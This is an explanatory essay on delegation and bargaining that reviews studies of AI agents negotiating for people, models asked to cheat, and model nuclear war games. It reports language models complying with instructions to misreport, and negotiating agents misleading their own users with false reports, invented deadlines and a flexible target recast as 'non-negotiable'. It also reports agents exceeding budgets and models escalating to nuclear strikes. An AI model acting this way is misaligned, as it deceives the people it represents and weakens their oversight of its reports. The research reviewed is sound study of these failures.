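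When Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) allowed punishment, principals became much more willing to delegate, because delegating an unfair decision let them shift the punishment to the agent. But agents tended to choose fairer outcomes, and the rate of fair outcomes was about the same as without delegation. A human delegate who expects punishment has a stake of their own, which can restrain them even when the principal would prefer a more selfish choice. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) reports that acting through an intermediary also reduces the credit people receive for good deeds.

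Companies may use intermediaries for similar reasons. De Melo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others on drug companies, which prefer to use an intermediary when they raise a price dramatically. Consumers are less angry when an intermediary raises the price than when the company does it itself.

A principal can falsely claim to have delegated a decision. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers in an ultimatum game could hand their decision to a third party and send the responder a message about whether they had done so, which the responder could not check. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and said that someone else had. The mill's director could likewise choose a harsh surcharge personally and blame it on pricing software.

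### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can also make dishonesty easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people report ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, using one of three methods.

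| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who chose full honesty |
|---|---|
| The person | 95% |
| A program following exact rules | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples that the person selected | About 50% |
| A program with a dial running from accuracy to profit | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures among those who did. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out the lie. To cheat with exact rules, someone has to tell the program to report a 6 when the die shows a 2, but with the dial they only have to ask for more profit.

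The 15 per cent may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as fully honest, so people choosing at random would have picked it about 14 per cent of the time. Some participants might have moved the dial slightly without intending much dishonesty. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

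In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and people did not ask the model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human. The researchers then passed the instructions to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted. Many of them refused to cheat anyway, while the language models nearly always complied.

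Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison using an earnings tax that went to the Red Cross. When instructed to cheat fully, people complied between 25 and 40 per cent of the time across the two tasks. Four language models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Warnings about honesty reduced the models' compliance, but in the die task only an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked well on all four. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

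The human delegates in this experiment served dishonest principals less faithfully than the models did, partly because they had moral qualms about cheating. A principal who wants to bluff might therefore prefer a model. But if counterparts know that models will readily lie for their principals, they have less reason to believe a model's claims about its limits or its other offers.

The contrast with the experiments by de Melo and colleagues comes partly from how people gave their instructions. Their participants had to specify an offer or an answer, which left little room for deniability. This cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty in the die task also fell when people wrote exact rules. The tasks also differed, since refusing an unfair offer protects a person's own interests as well as a norm of fairness, while honestly reporting a low die roll only costs the person money. *Social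 physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

None of these experiments tested threats, but vague goals could plausibly have a similar effect there. The mill's director might hesitate to write "threaten to stop the bakery's ovens" but be comfortable telling a program to collect as many surcharges as possible.

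### What shifted blame does to a threat

If delegating reduces the punishment that a principal expects, it also weakens deterrence. Let s be the share of the punishment that still reaches the principal when a delegate commits the forbidden act. The condition for deterring the principal changes from p × L > G to

p × s × L > G.

In the earlier example of the reserved flour, the mill could gain 6 and a lawsuit would cost it 30, so a chance of punishment above 20 per cent deters it. If the mill sells through a delegate and only half of the punishment falls on the delegate, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. If only a fifth does, even certain punishment only cancels the gain.

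The part of the punishment that falls on a human delegate may still deter them. Suppose a broker would earn a commission of 1 on the sale and bear the other half of the punishment, a loss of 15. The broker will refuse to sell the flour if the chance of punishment is above about 7 per cent, so the sale may not happen even though the mill has become harder to deter. Similarly, Bartling and Fischbacher's agents chose fairer outcomes when they faced punishment.

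If the delegate is a program with no stake, blaming it has no such effect. The bakery might refuse to deal with the program again, or demand that the mill switch it off, but these steps deter the sale only if they harm the mill or lower the program's score. Otherwise, the half of the punishment that would have stopped the broker does not affect the decision.

The experiments don't show how large s would be in a dispute between firms or states. They measured how people punish unfairness over small sums, when they may be acting from anger and have little reason to build a reputation. The bakery will need flour next year, so it has more reason to pursue the mill, whoever arranged the sale. It could also agree a penalty of 30 in advance for any sale of its reserved flour, whether by the director, a broker or a program. If the bakery could enforce that penalty, using a delegate would not reduce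 the mill's expected loss.

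## How do AI models bargain when they represent someone?

Most of the programs in those experiments followed rules people had written in advance. A language model can negotiate in its own words and decide for itself when to concede, and some companies already let it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

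A model that loses nothing from a bad deal may not hold out for a good one as its principal would. The deals alone can't show whether this happened, because the principal might have conceded too. Researchers need a baseline, such as the deals people reach when bargaining over the same money, or the split that theory predicts for someone with the principal's gains and losses.

### A market of delegates

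In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade their belongings for them, in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Each person had $100 to spend and later received a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the messaging service Slack without consulting the employees, who met afterwards to hand over the goods.

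Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, but only one determined who got what. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Anthropic told the participants about this only at the end.

The agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. To measure the effect of a stronger model, Anthropic looked at the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller than a Haiku agent, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was 12 or 13 per cent of the average price of about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same owner and buyer both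 times.

If these two effects are additive, they almost cancel when both sides have the stronger model, and the price between two Opus agents would be only 23 cents higher than between two Haiku agents. On price, an upgrade therefore mostly moves money from one principal to the other, as sending a tougher delegate did in the theoretical examples. But people with Opus also completed about two more deals each, so some of their advantage may not have come at anyone's expense.

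The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other. Without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. A human agent who bargains badly may lose the client, but the client has a reason to switch only if they can recognise a poor deal.

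Telling an agent to bargain aggressively, as one participant did with "negotiate hard and lowball at first", had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions did get about $6 more per item, but in their interviews they had also named asking prices about $26 higher than other sellers had. No significant effect remained once Anthropic adjusted for this difference.

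The agents could follow instructions about style. A participant called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, and it did so throughout. It also stated in its advertisement for a bike that it had up to $100 to spend. A seller then asked $75 for a folding bike, Rowan's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65, halfway between the two. Schelling's house buyer tried hard to stop the seller from counting on the extra money he could pay, whereas Rowan's agent revealed its limit before anyone had made an offer. This may have cost Rowan little, since every participant had started with the same $100.

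Project Deal had no market in which the employees haggled for themselves, so it can't show whether they would have held out for better prices than their agents did. Some of them probably wouldn't have tried very hard, because they were trading spare belongings with colleagues and using money from their employer. An agent that pressed a colleague for the last three dollars could have represented such an employee less faithfully than one that didn't.

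### Who gives way

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who did have money at stake. They put 216 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. The players took turns proposing trades, and each made three proposals. Everyone played two games, and the researchers paid them the gain in their chips' value from one of the two.

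The researchers then gave the same starting positions and information to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also wrote a program specifically for the game. It estimated how much the other players valued their chips, based on the trades they had accepted or refused, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 per cent of the largest possible total gain and groups of people achieved 59 per cent, but they traded very differently. People usually proposed swapping similar numbers of chips. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and more of their proposals than people's would have left the proposer worse off. For example, a player who values red chips at 30 cents loses a dollar by giving five of them for one green chip worth 50 cents. The other models accepted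 most of these offers. GPT-4o also tended to trade chips away early and then lack them when a better trade came up.

The purpose-built program asked for more chips than it offered. The other players, all copies of the same program, often refused, but its groups still achieved the largest share of the possible gain, between 74 and 80 per cent. The program had no more of a stake than the language models did, so lacking a stake doesn't in itself make a bargainer soft.

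Qian and colleagues kept people, models and programs in separate groups. When a model makes a generous offer to a copy of itself, the chips stay within the group, so the group's total doesn't measure how much the model would lose to a tougher counterpart.

Liang and Xu tested whether models bargain as theory predicts. In their game, a buyer and a seller negotiate over an order of goods and the total payment for it. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree. The study covers 9,840 negotiations involving nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model bargained against a copy of itself.

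Both agents knew each side's discount factor, which measures how patient it is. The models agreed 98.9 per cent of the time but took almost three rounds on average, where the theory predicts one or two. They also divided the gain more evenly than the theory predicts.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's predicted share | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
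| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

In both cases the patient side gave up part of its advantage and the impatient side got more than its position justified. All nine models showed this tendency towards an even split. Only the patient side conceded too much, so it would be misleading to say that the models concede too easily. Offers of 40 to 50 per cent in ultimatum games suggest that people have a similar tendency, so an even split isn't good evidence that a delegate cares less than a person would.

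Patience still had a large effect on the split. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in buyers' shares that the main experiment's design could explain, although the design explained only about 15 per cent of all the variation. The discount factor was just a number in the prompt, but a model got more when the prompt gave it the higher number. This fits the equivalence argument, at least in direction, because the models responded to a loss from waiting that they didn't bear.

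Liang and Xu point out that a firm can choose the discount factor in its agent's prompt, which they call "strategic patience" and distinguish from the principal's actual cost of delay. The bakery's owner could therefore create a patient delegate, like the one in Rubinstein's game, just by editing the prompt.

### Deals worse than no deal

A delegate can sign a deal that leaves its principal worse off than no deal, which is a worse failure than bargaining softly. Liang and Xu told both agents to reject any contract with a negative profit. The least capable models still made such deals in 19.2 per cent of their negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the most capable.

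Rates varied widely even within the lowest tier. GPT-4o-mini made losing deals in 36 per cent of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 per cent, but Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in only 3 per cent. Gemini-2.5-Flash was the only one of the three that could reason at length before answering. The two weakest models were also the oldest in the study, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from reasoning.

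In about four-fifths of the losing deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn by reselling the goods. Expected revenue is easy to overestimate. Suppose demand averages 40 units and the buyer orders 40. With the study's figures, it will sell only about 36 on average, because demand sometimes falls short and the buyer can't sell more than 40 when demand is high. Its expected revenue is about 2,160. If the buyer pays 2,300 and assumes it will sell everything, it will expect a profit of 100, but it will lose about 140 on average.

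A personal stake might not prevent this mistake, since people also miscalculate with their own money. Software that checks the profit before the delegate signs would be more reliable, and Liang and Xu consider such checks necessary for weaker models.

Zhu and colleagues found a simpler failure in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where buying agents sometimes agreed to pay more than their budget. Comparing a price with a budget takes far less arithmetic than estimating revenue from uncertain demand. The agents may have lost track of the limit, or they may have treated it as advice, like the human intermediaries who reinterpreted the limits proposers had set for them.

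### What the delegate knows about its principal

A delegate also has to know what to hold out for. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, measured how well agents knew this when trading books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade the book for one they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare their rankings with their agents'.

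An agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61 per cent of the possible pairs of books, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. So an agent choosing between two of the ten books would pick the one its principal liked less nearly four times in ten, however well it bargained afterwards. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people, and much less because of how they traded, so a delegate with a large stake of its own would have had the same difficulty.

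Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Instructions play a larger role in other experiments. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied a marketplace in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. According to a summary by Qian and colleagues, the results varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly. Liang and Xu describe the same experiment as evidence that delegates inherit and amplify the differences between their principals. Giving everyone the same model may therefore do little to equalize their bargaining positions.

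Prompts also mattered a great deal in a competition organised at MIT by Vaccaro and colleagues. The 286 entrants wrote prompts for agents, which then took part in 182,812 negotiations. Warm agents reached agreement more often, while dominant agents claimed more of the value when they made a deal.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's. The entrants in the competition were trying to write a winning prompt, whereas most people in Project Deal made a few remarks in a short interview. Asking an agent to be aggressive may change its tone without telling it which offers to refuse. An asking price is more specific, and the sellers in Project Deal who named higher prices got more, though probably in part because some of them had more valuable things to sell.

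### Keeping the principal involved

The agents in both of Anthropic's markets worked alone once trading began. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the principal, called the user in the paper, stays in contact. The study ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games, including haggling over a used car, splitting $100 and dividing camping supplies. The eight models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Qwen3.6 Plus, 3.7 Plus and 3.8 Flash, and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

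In the runs without a user, each agent received a written description of its principal's preferences and negotiated alone. In the other runs, one side's agent had to learn the preferences by talking to a user. It could consult the user at any turn, and it needed the user's consent before a deal became final. The user never saw the messages between the two agents. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, so no people took part in the negotiations.

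Pan and colleagues also tried two less active users. One sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and the other talked normally at first and then switched to neutral replies. The last two columns in the table give the share of runs in which an agent misled or improperly pressured the user or the counterpart.

| The user's role | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the user | Misconduct towards the counterpart |
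|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | – | 2.6% |
| Neutral replies only | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Agents with an active user bargained harder. On average they opened with more ambitious demands, and in six of the seven games they conceded in smaller steps. They made 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for the other agents. The gain in payout was largest where the two sides were only competing over money, at 36 per cent in a sale of a single good and 26 per cent in the division of $100. An active user made no significant difference to the payout in the two games where players had to find exchanges that suited both.

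Only one side had a user in these runs. In a dispute over a single price, whatever one side gains, the other loses, so the benefit might shrink or vanish if both principals stayed involved.

Agents here gained nothing from a user who gave only neutral replies, although human negotiators often behave differently when they are accountable to the people they represent. The agents seem to have needed what the user told them. About half of the gain from having a user came from the opening conversation alone, even though the agents without a user already had a written account of the same preferences. Some of the rest may have come from the user's right to reject the final deal, which forced an agent to keep negotiating if it had accepted too little.

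The agents also exaggerated their principals' demands more often when a user was active. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4 per cent of runs with an active user, compared with 2.9 per cent without a user. In one run, the user explained that a figure was only a target and warned the agent not to make up a firmer limit, but the agent then told the counterpart that the figure was "non-negotiable".

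This is an attempt at commitment in Schelling's sense, but with nothing to enforce it. The tactic was barely correlated with how much the agents earned (typically 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match). It could easily have done harm. Suppose the bakery's owner wants to pay the mill about 45 for an order but would go up to 60, and the mill can't accept less than 50. If her delegate insists that 45 is final and the mill believes it, there is no deal, although both sides would have accepted any price from 50 to 60.

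Some of the agents' other behaviour is harder to explain as bargaining. They gave users false or incomplete reports, claimed to have made offers they hadn't made, and invented deadlines. One agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller refused to lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Another told a user who had been giving neutral replies that it would make a counteroffer, but it accepted the other side's proposal instead and then blamed "the system". The most common problem in the agents' dealings with counterparts was misstating facts about the negotiation, such as the size of a concession.

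This misconduct was essentially uncorrelated with payout. It became more common in longer negotiations, but length explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards counterparts. The 14.3 per cent partly reflects a new opportunity, because an agent without a user has nobody to misreport to. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of its runs, but GPT-5.6 Terra did so in fewer than 2 per cent. Pan and colleagues used another language model to identify these cases.

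A principal who stays in touch with her delegate gets a better price on average, but she has to judge each offer from the delegate's reports, and with some models those reports are often wrong.

### Why delegates concede

Lack of a stake is a poor explanation for the soft bargaining in these studies. Opus and Haiku both had nothing to lose, yet Opus sold the same goods for more. Liang and Xu found a similar gap between two OpenAI models. As a seller, GPT-5.2 kept about 65 per cent of the gain against the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept only 48 per cent when it sold to GPT-5.2. In the user-presence study, the same models bargained harder after talking to someone, though this gave them no stake. All of these models may still hold out less than they would if they had something to lose. Only the chip game compared models with people who had money at risk, and those people differed from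 the models in far more than their stakes.

Weak strategy explains more, including most of the losing deals, which disappeared among the most capable models, and probably much of the gap between stronger and weaker models from the same company. Part of GPT-5.2's advantage as a seller came from holding out longer, but giving it more time to reason shortened its negotiations without changing how the two sides split the gain. The results for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max are even harder to explain this way. When it bargained with copies of itself, it captured almost 99 per cent of the available gain before counting losses from delay, so it clearly understood the contracts. But it kept only 27 per cent when selling to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

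Training might account for this. AI companies train models to be helpful and pleasant to the people they talk to, and in a negotiation the model is talking to the counterpart. Qian and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid friction from cooperative dialogues, and that they may also have learned to avoid risk and unequal outcomes, but they didn't test this. Liang and Xu doubt that one common effect of training could explain their results, because such an effect should have pushed every company's models in roughly the same direction. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got on average 70 per cent of the gain with Alibaba's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. But each company trains its models differently, so training could still explain these differences.

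Instructions with little detail clearly left principals worse off in Project Swap, and the benefit of an opening conversation in the user-presence study suggests the same. But missing detail can't explain the even splits in the supply-chain game, where every agent's prompt included the costs, the resale price and both discount factors. Those splits look more like a fairness norm that the models picked up from human writing or later training, though none of these experiments isolates the cause.

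Several of these explanations may be right, each for different models. The clearest evidence of overly generous offers comes from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024. Newer models may behave differently, and in the user-presence study Claude Sonnet 5 earned almost as much without a user as with one. Researchers could separate the explanations by varying one factor at a time in a single model.

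| What the researchers change | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the prompt describes a loss as the model's own or the principal's | No stake | The model concedes less when the loss is its own |
| Whether the model has had training to be agreeable | Training | The trained version concedes more, though it calculates equally well |
| Whether the model has a tool that works out profits and good offers | Weak strategy | The model concedes less with the tool |
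| Whether the prompt gives the principal's limits, priorities and cost of delay in full | Thin instructions | The model concedes less with the full prompt |

Telling a model that a loss is its own is a weak test of whether a stake matters, because it changes only the description. Researchers could change the stake itself with human delegates, by giving them the same written instructions as the model and paying some a flat fee and others a share of what they win. If the people on a flat fee conceded as readily as the model and those on commission didn't, a missing stake would be a better explanation for the model's concessions than it seems now. If both groups held out longer than the model, something else would have to explain them.

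## Can a threat move a delegate that has nothing to lose?

An AI delegate has no business or savings of its own for a counterpart to threaten, so a threat can change what it does only if the loss would fall on something that affects its choices. The loss might fall on the principal, whose losses the delegate may take into account. A court might also make the principal pay afterwards, which gives the principal a reason to set up the delegate more carefully. Or someone might threaten the AI system itself with shutdown or replacement.

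### Threats to harm the principal

Under the two-weight condition, a threat against the bakery moves its delegate if the delegate gives the bakery's losses enough weight. But some language models don't seem to weigh the loss at all. In preliminary experiments for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others gave in even to pointless threats, and strong models often gave in to these as much as to ordinary ones.

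In the bakery's case, a pointless threat might be that the mill will repaint its lorries unless the bakery pays a surcharge of 8. The bakery loses nothing from the repainting, so its delegate should refuse however likely the mill is to do it. A delegate that pays is reacting to the wording of the threat rather than to a loss. The researchers suspect that the models' training text contains very few pointless threats, and that even those usually work. Before running their main experiments, they had to tell the models explicitly not to give in to such threats.

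### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne tested threats in much longer contests. In his 2026 tournament, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 warheads but a much larger army.

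On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose its actual move, without seeing the opponent's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. The models read a description of each option, but each also had a number that they did not see. Returning to the positions held before the crisis was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, a limited nuclear strike was 450 and strategic nuclear war was 1,000. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

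Threats usually did not make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. They de-escalated after 18 per cent of actions at least as severe as a tactical nuclear strike, though an appendix gives a lower figure of 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) for tactical use. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them.

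Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they chose was returning to the pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself when it gives wins and losses.

| Model | Open-ended games, won–lost | Games with a deadline, won–lost | Average action, open-ended | Average action, with a deadline |
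|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents came to rely on this and exploited it by escalating. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats, seven times as many as Claude, but it consistently did less than it had threatened. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but in the middle of the escalation scale, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced.

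With a deadline, GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint became an advantage. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won immediately. Claude did not surrender, but the scoring rule gave GPT-5.2 the territory because it had chosen the higher action.

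Payne also concludes that credible threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, and the game reached nuclear weapons on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Credibility was equally high when GPT-5.2 played itself, but that game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game of each kind, the difference could easily come from the models.

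### Were the models ignoring losses?

The low rates of de-escalation are a poor measure of deterrence, and so are weak evidence that the models gave their states' losses little weight. An opponent that stays at its current level may be complying with a deterrent threat, but Payne's count of conditional threats groups it with opponents that escalated. The 25 per cent rate after nuclear moves also needs to be compared with the rate after conventional attacks. Nuclear moves would look fairly effective if that rate were 10 per cent, but counterproductive if it were 40 per cent.

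The scoring gave models a strong reason not to back down. Suppose one side chooses a nuclear threat, at 350, while the other is at 175. If the second side returns to 0, it doubles the gap and loses territory twice as fast, whereas matching the threat closes the gap. Fighting wore down each side's forces, but the victory conditions did not count dead civilians.

The instructions also attached losses to backing down, as the bet made by Schelling's house buyer did. In one scenario, looking weak would cause a cascade of defections among allies, and in another, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A faithful delegate for a state in that position might also have refused to concede.

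GPT-5.2 had nothing of its own to lose, but the prospect of its state's defeat appears to have changed what it did. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and it launched a limited strike. This evidence is limited because the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in their content.

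Another objection is that the losses were imaginary and the models were playing characters. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, and this reputation often appeared in Gemini's explanations of its moves. The nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao, quoted in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*, suggests that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. But people in war games don't face real losses either, so a fair test would compare models and people in the same game.

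Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games between models provide data about models, not about human decisions in war. They suggest that the models escalated because writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length but has little on how to end a war or tolerate a defeat, and because governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. A model that learned from such statements could be harder to threaten than the leaders who made them, because it would have seen little of their private doubts.

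In the study's most widely reported result, tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95 per cent of the games. According to *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post criticising the study, even the most aggressive model chose actions at that level or above at most 11 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true because the two sides made about 32 choices between them in a game of average length. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 97 per cent of games would include at least one.

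The post also objects to the game's random accidents, which could only make an action more severe. These accidents caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level. Gemini started the third deliberately.

### Other tests of models in crises

Some tests without the tournament's scoring found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend one of several listed options in expert-written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in at most 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. At a rate of 2 per cent per choice, a game with 32 choices would still include at least one nuclear strike nearly half the time.

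To some prompts, Jensen and colleagues added one sentence saying the state's survival was at risk and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. These additions significantly increased nuclear threats and use in three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. A faithful delegate might well take more risks if its state could be destroyed, but the mention of a strike could also have caused the increase.

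The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked a model each escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Both the principal and anyone threatening such a delegate would have trouble predicting its response.

Leo Keay's essay for the British defence institute RUSI, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, describes simulations that gave a model military doctrine and historical cases and made it weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining. The essay gives no figures, so it's hard to tell how much these results differ from Payne's. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and conclude in *Where Does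 AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of escalation is still unknown.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models directly with people by running a US-China crisis game with 214 national security experts and having the models simulate the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their responses. Jensen and colleagues note that the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would have been more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

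One of its results is that describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did. Pacifists and sociopaths would respond very differently to a threat, so a delegate that acts the same for both must be unfaithful to at least one. Those models are now several generations old, and more recent ones do adapt to some facts about the state they act for. When models acted for China, for example, a quarter of the answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed in detail referred to the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

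Models can also bring in preferences that the principal doesn't share. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which a missile battery is about to kill 1,000 of a country's civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 destroyed the battery in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese, but in none when they were American. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when acting for the United States against China, and in none when acting for China against the United States. The principal faced the same loss in each case, so China would have had a much less protective delegate than the United States. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker version.

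*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

All of this is weak evidence about how real states would use AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to hand over a launch decision, since political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accepts war games for exposing a model's failures but opposes using them to inform military planning without an auditable case that doing so is safe. The unrealistic role matters less for commercial delegates, because companies already let models respond to counterparts' demands. The bigger limitation is that nobody in these games could lose money or lives.

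### Threats to take the principal to court

People who act for others work under the threat of legal consequences. *AI Agents and the Law*, by Riedl and Desai, gives the example of a principal who authorises an agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document. The agent spends $150 and has to pay the extra $50. Human agents can also face criminal penalties for misconduct. A program has no money to pay the $50 and can't be sent to prison.

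Even with people, the threat of damages is only as strong as their ability to pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, in which a person owns too little to pay what a court might order.

Suppose a broker promises the mill that the bakery will buy a large quantity of flour. There is a 10 per cent chance that the bakery can't take it, in which case the mill loses 100. The broker could reduce that chance to 2 per cent by first checking the bakery's orders, which costs 4. The check reduces the expected loss by 8, so it is worth making. But if the broker must compensate the mill, the broker's decision depends on how much the broker owns.

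| What the broker owns | Expected payment without the check | Expected payment with the check | Saving | Does the broker make the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 10 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| 60 | 6 | 1.2 | 4.8 | Yes |
| 30 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

A broker with less than 50 has no financial reason to check. Higher damages wouldn't help, because a broker who owns 30 can't pay more than 30, whether the court orders 100 or 1,000.

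An AI delegate is in the bottom row, so liability gives it no reason to be careful unless its score includes the damages. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents, which operate at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret.

Agency law can shift the penalty to someone able to pay it. A principal is generally bound by what an agent does within its authority, including implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

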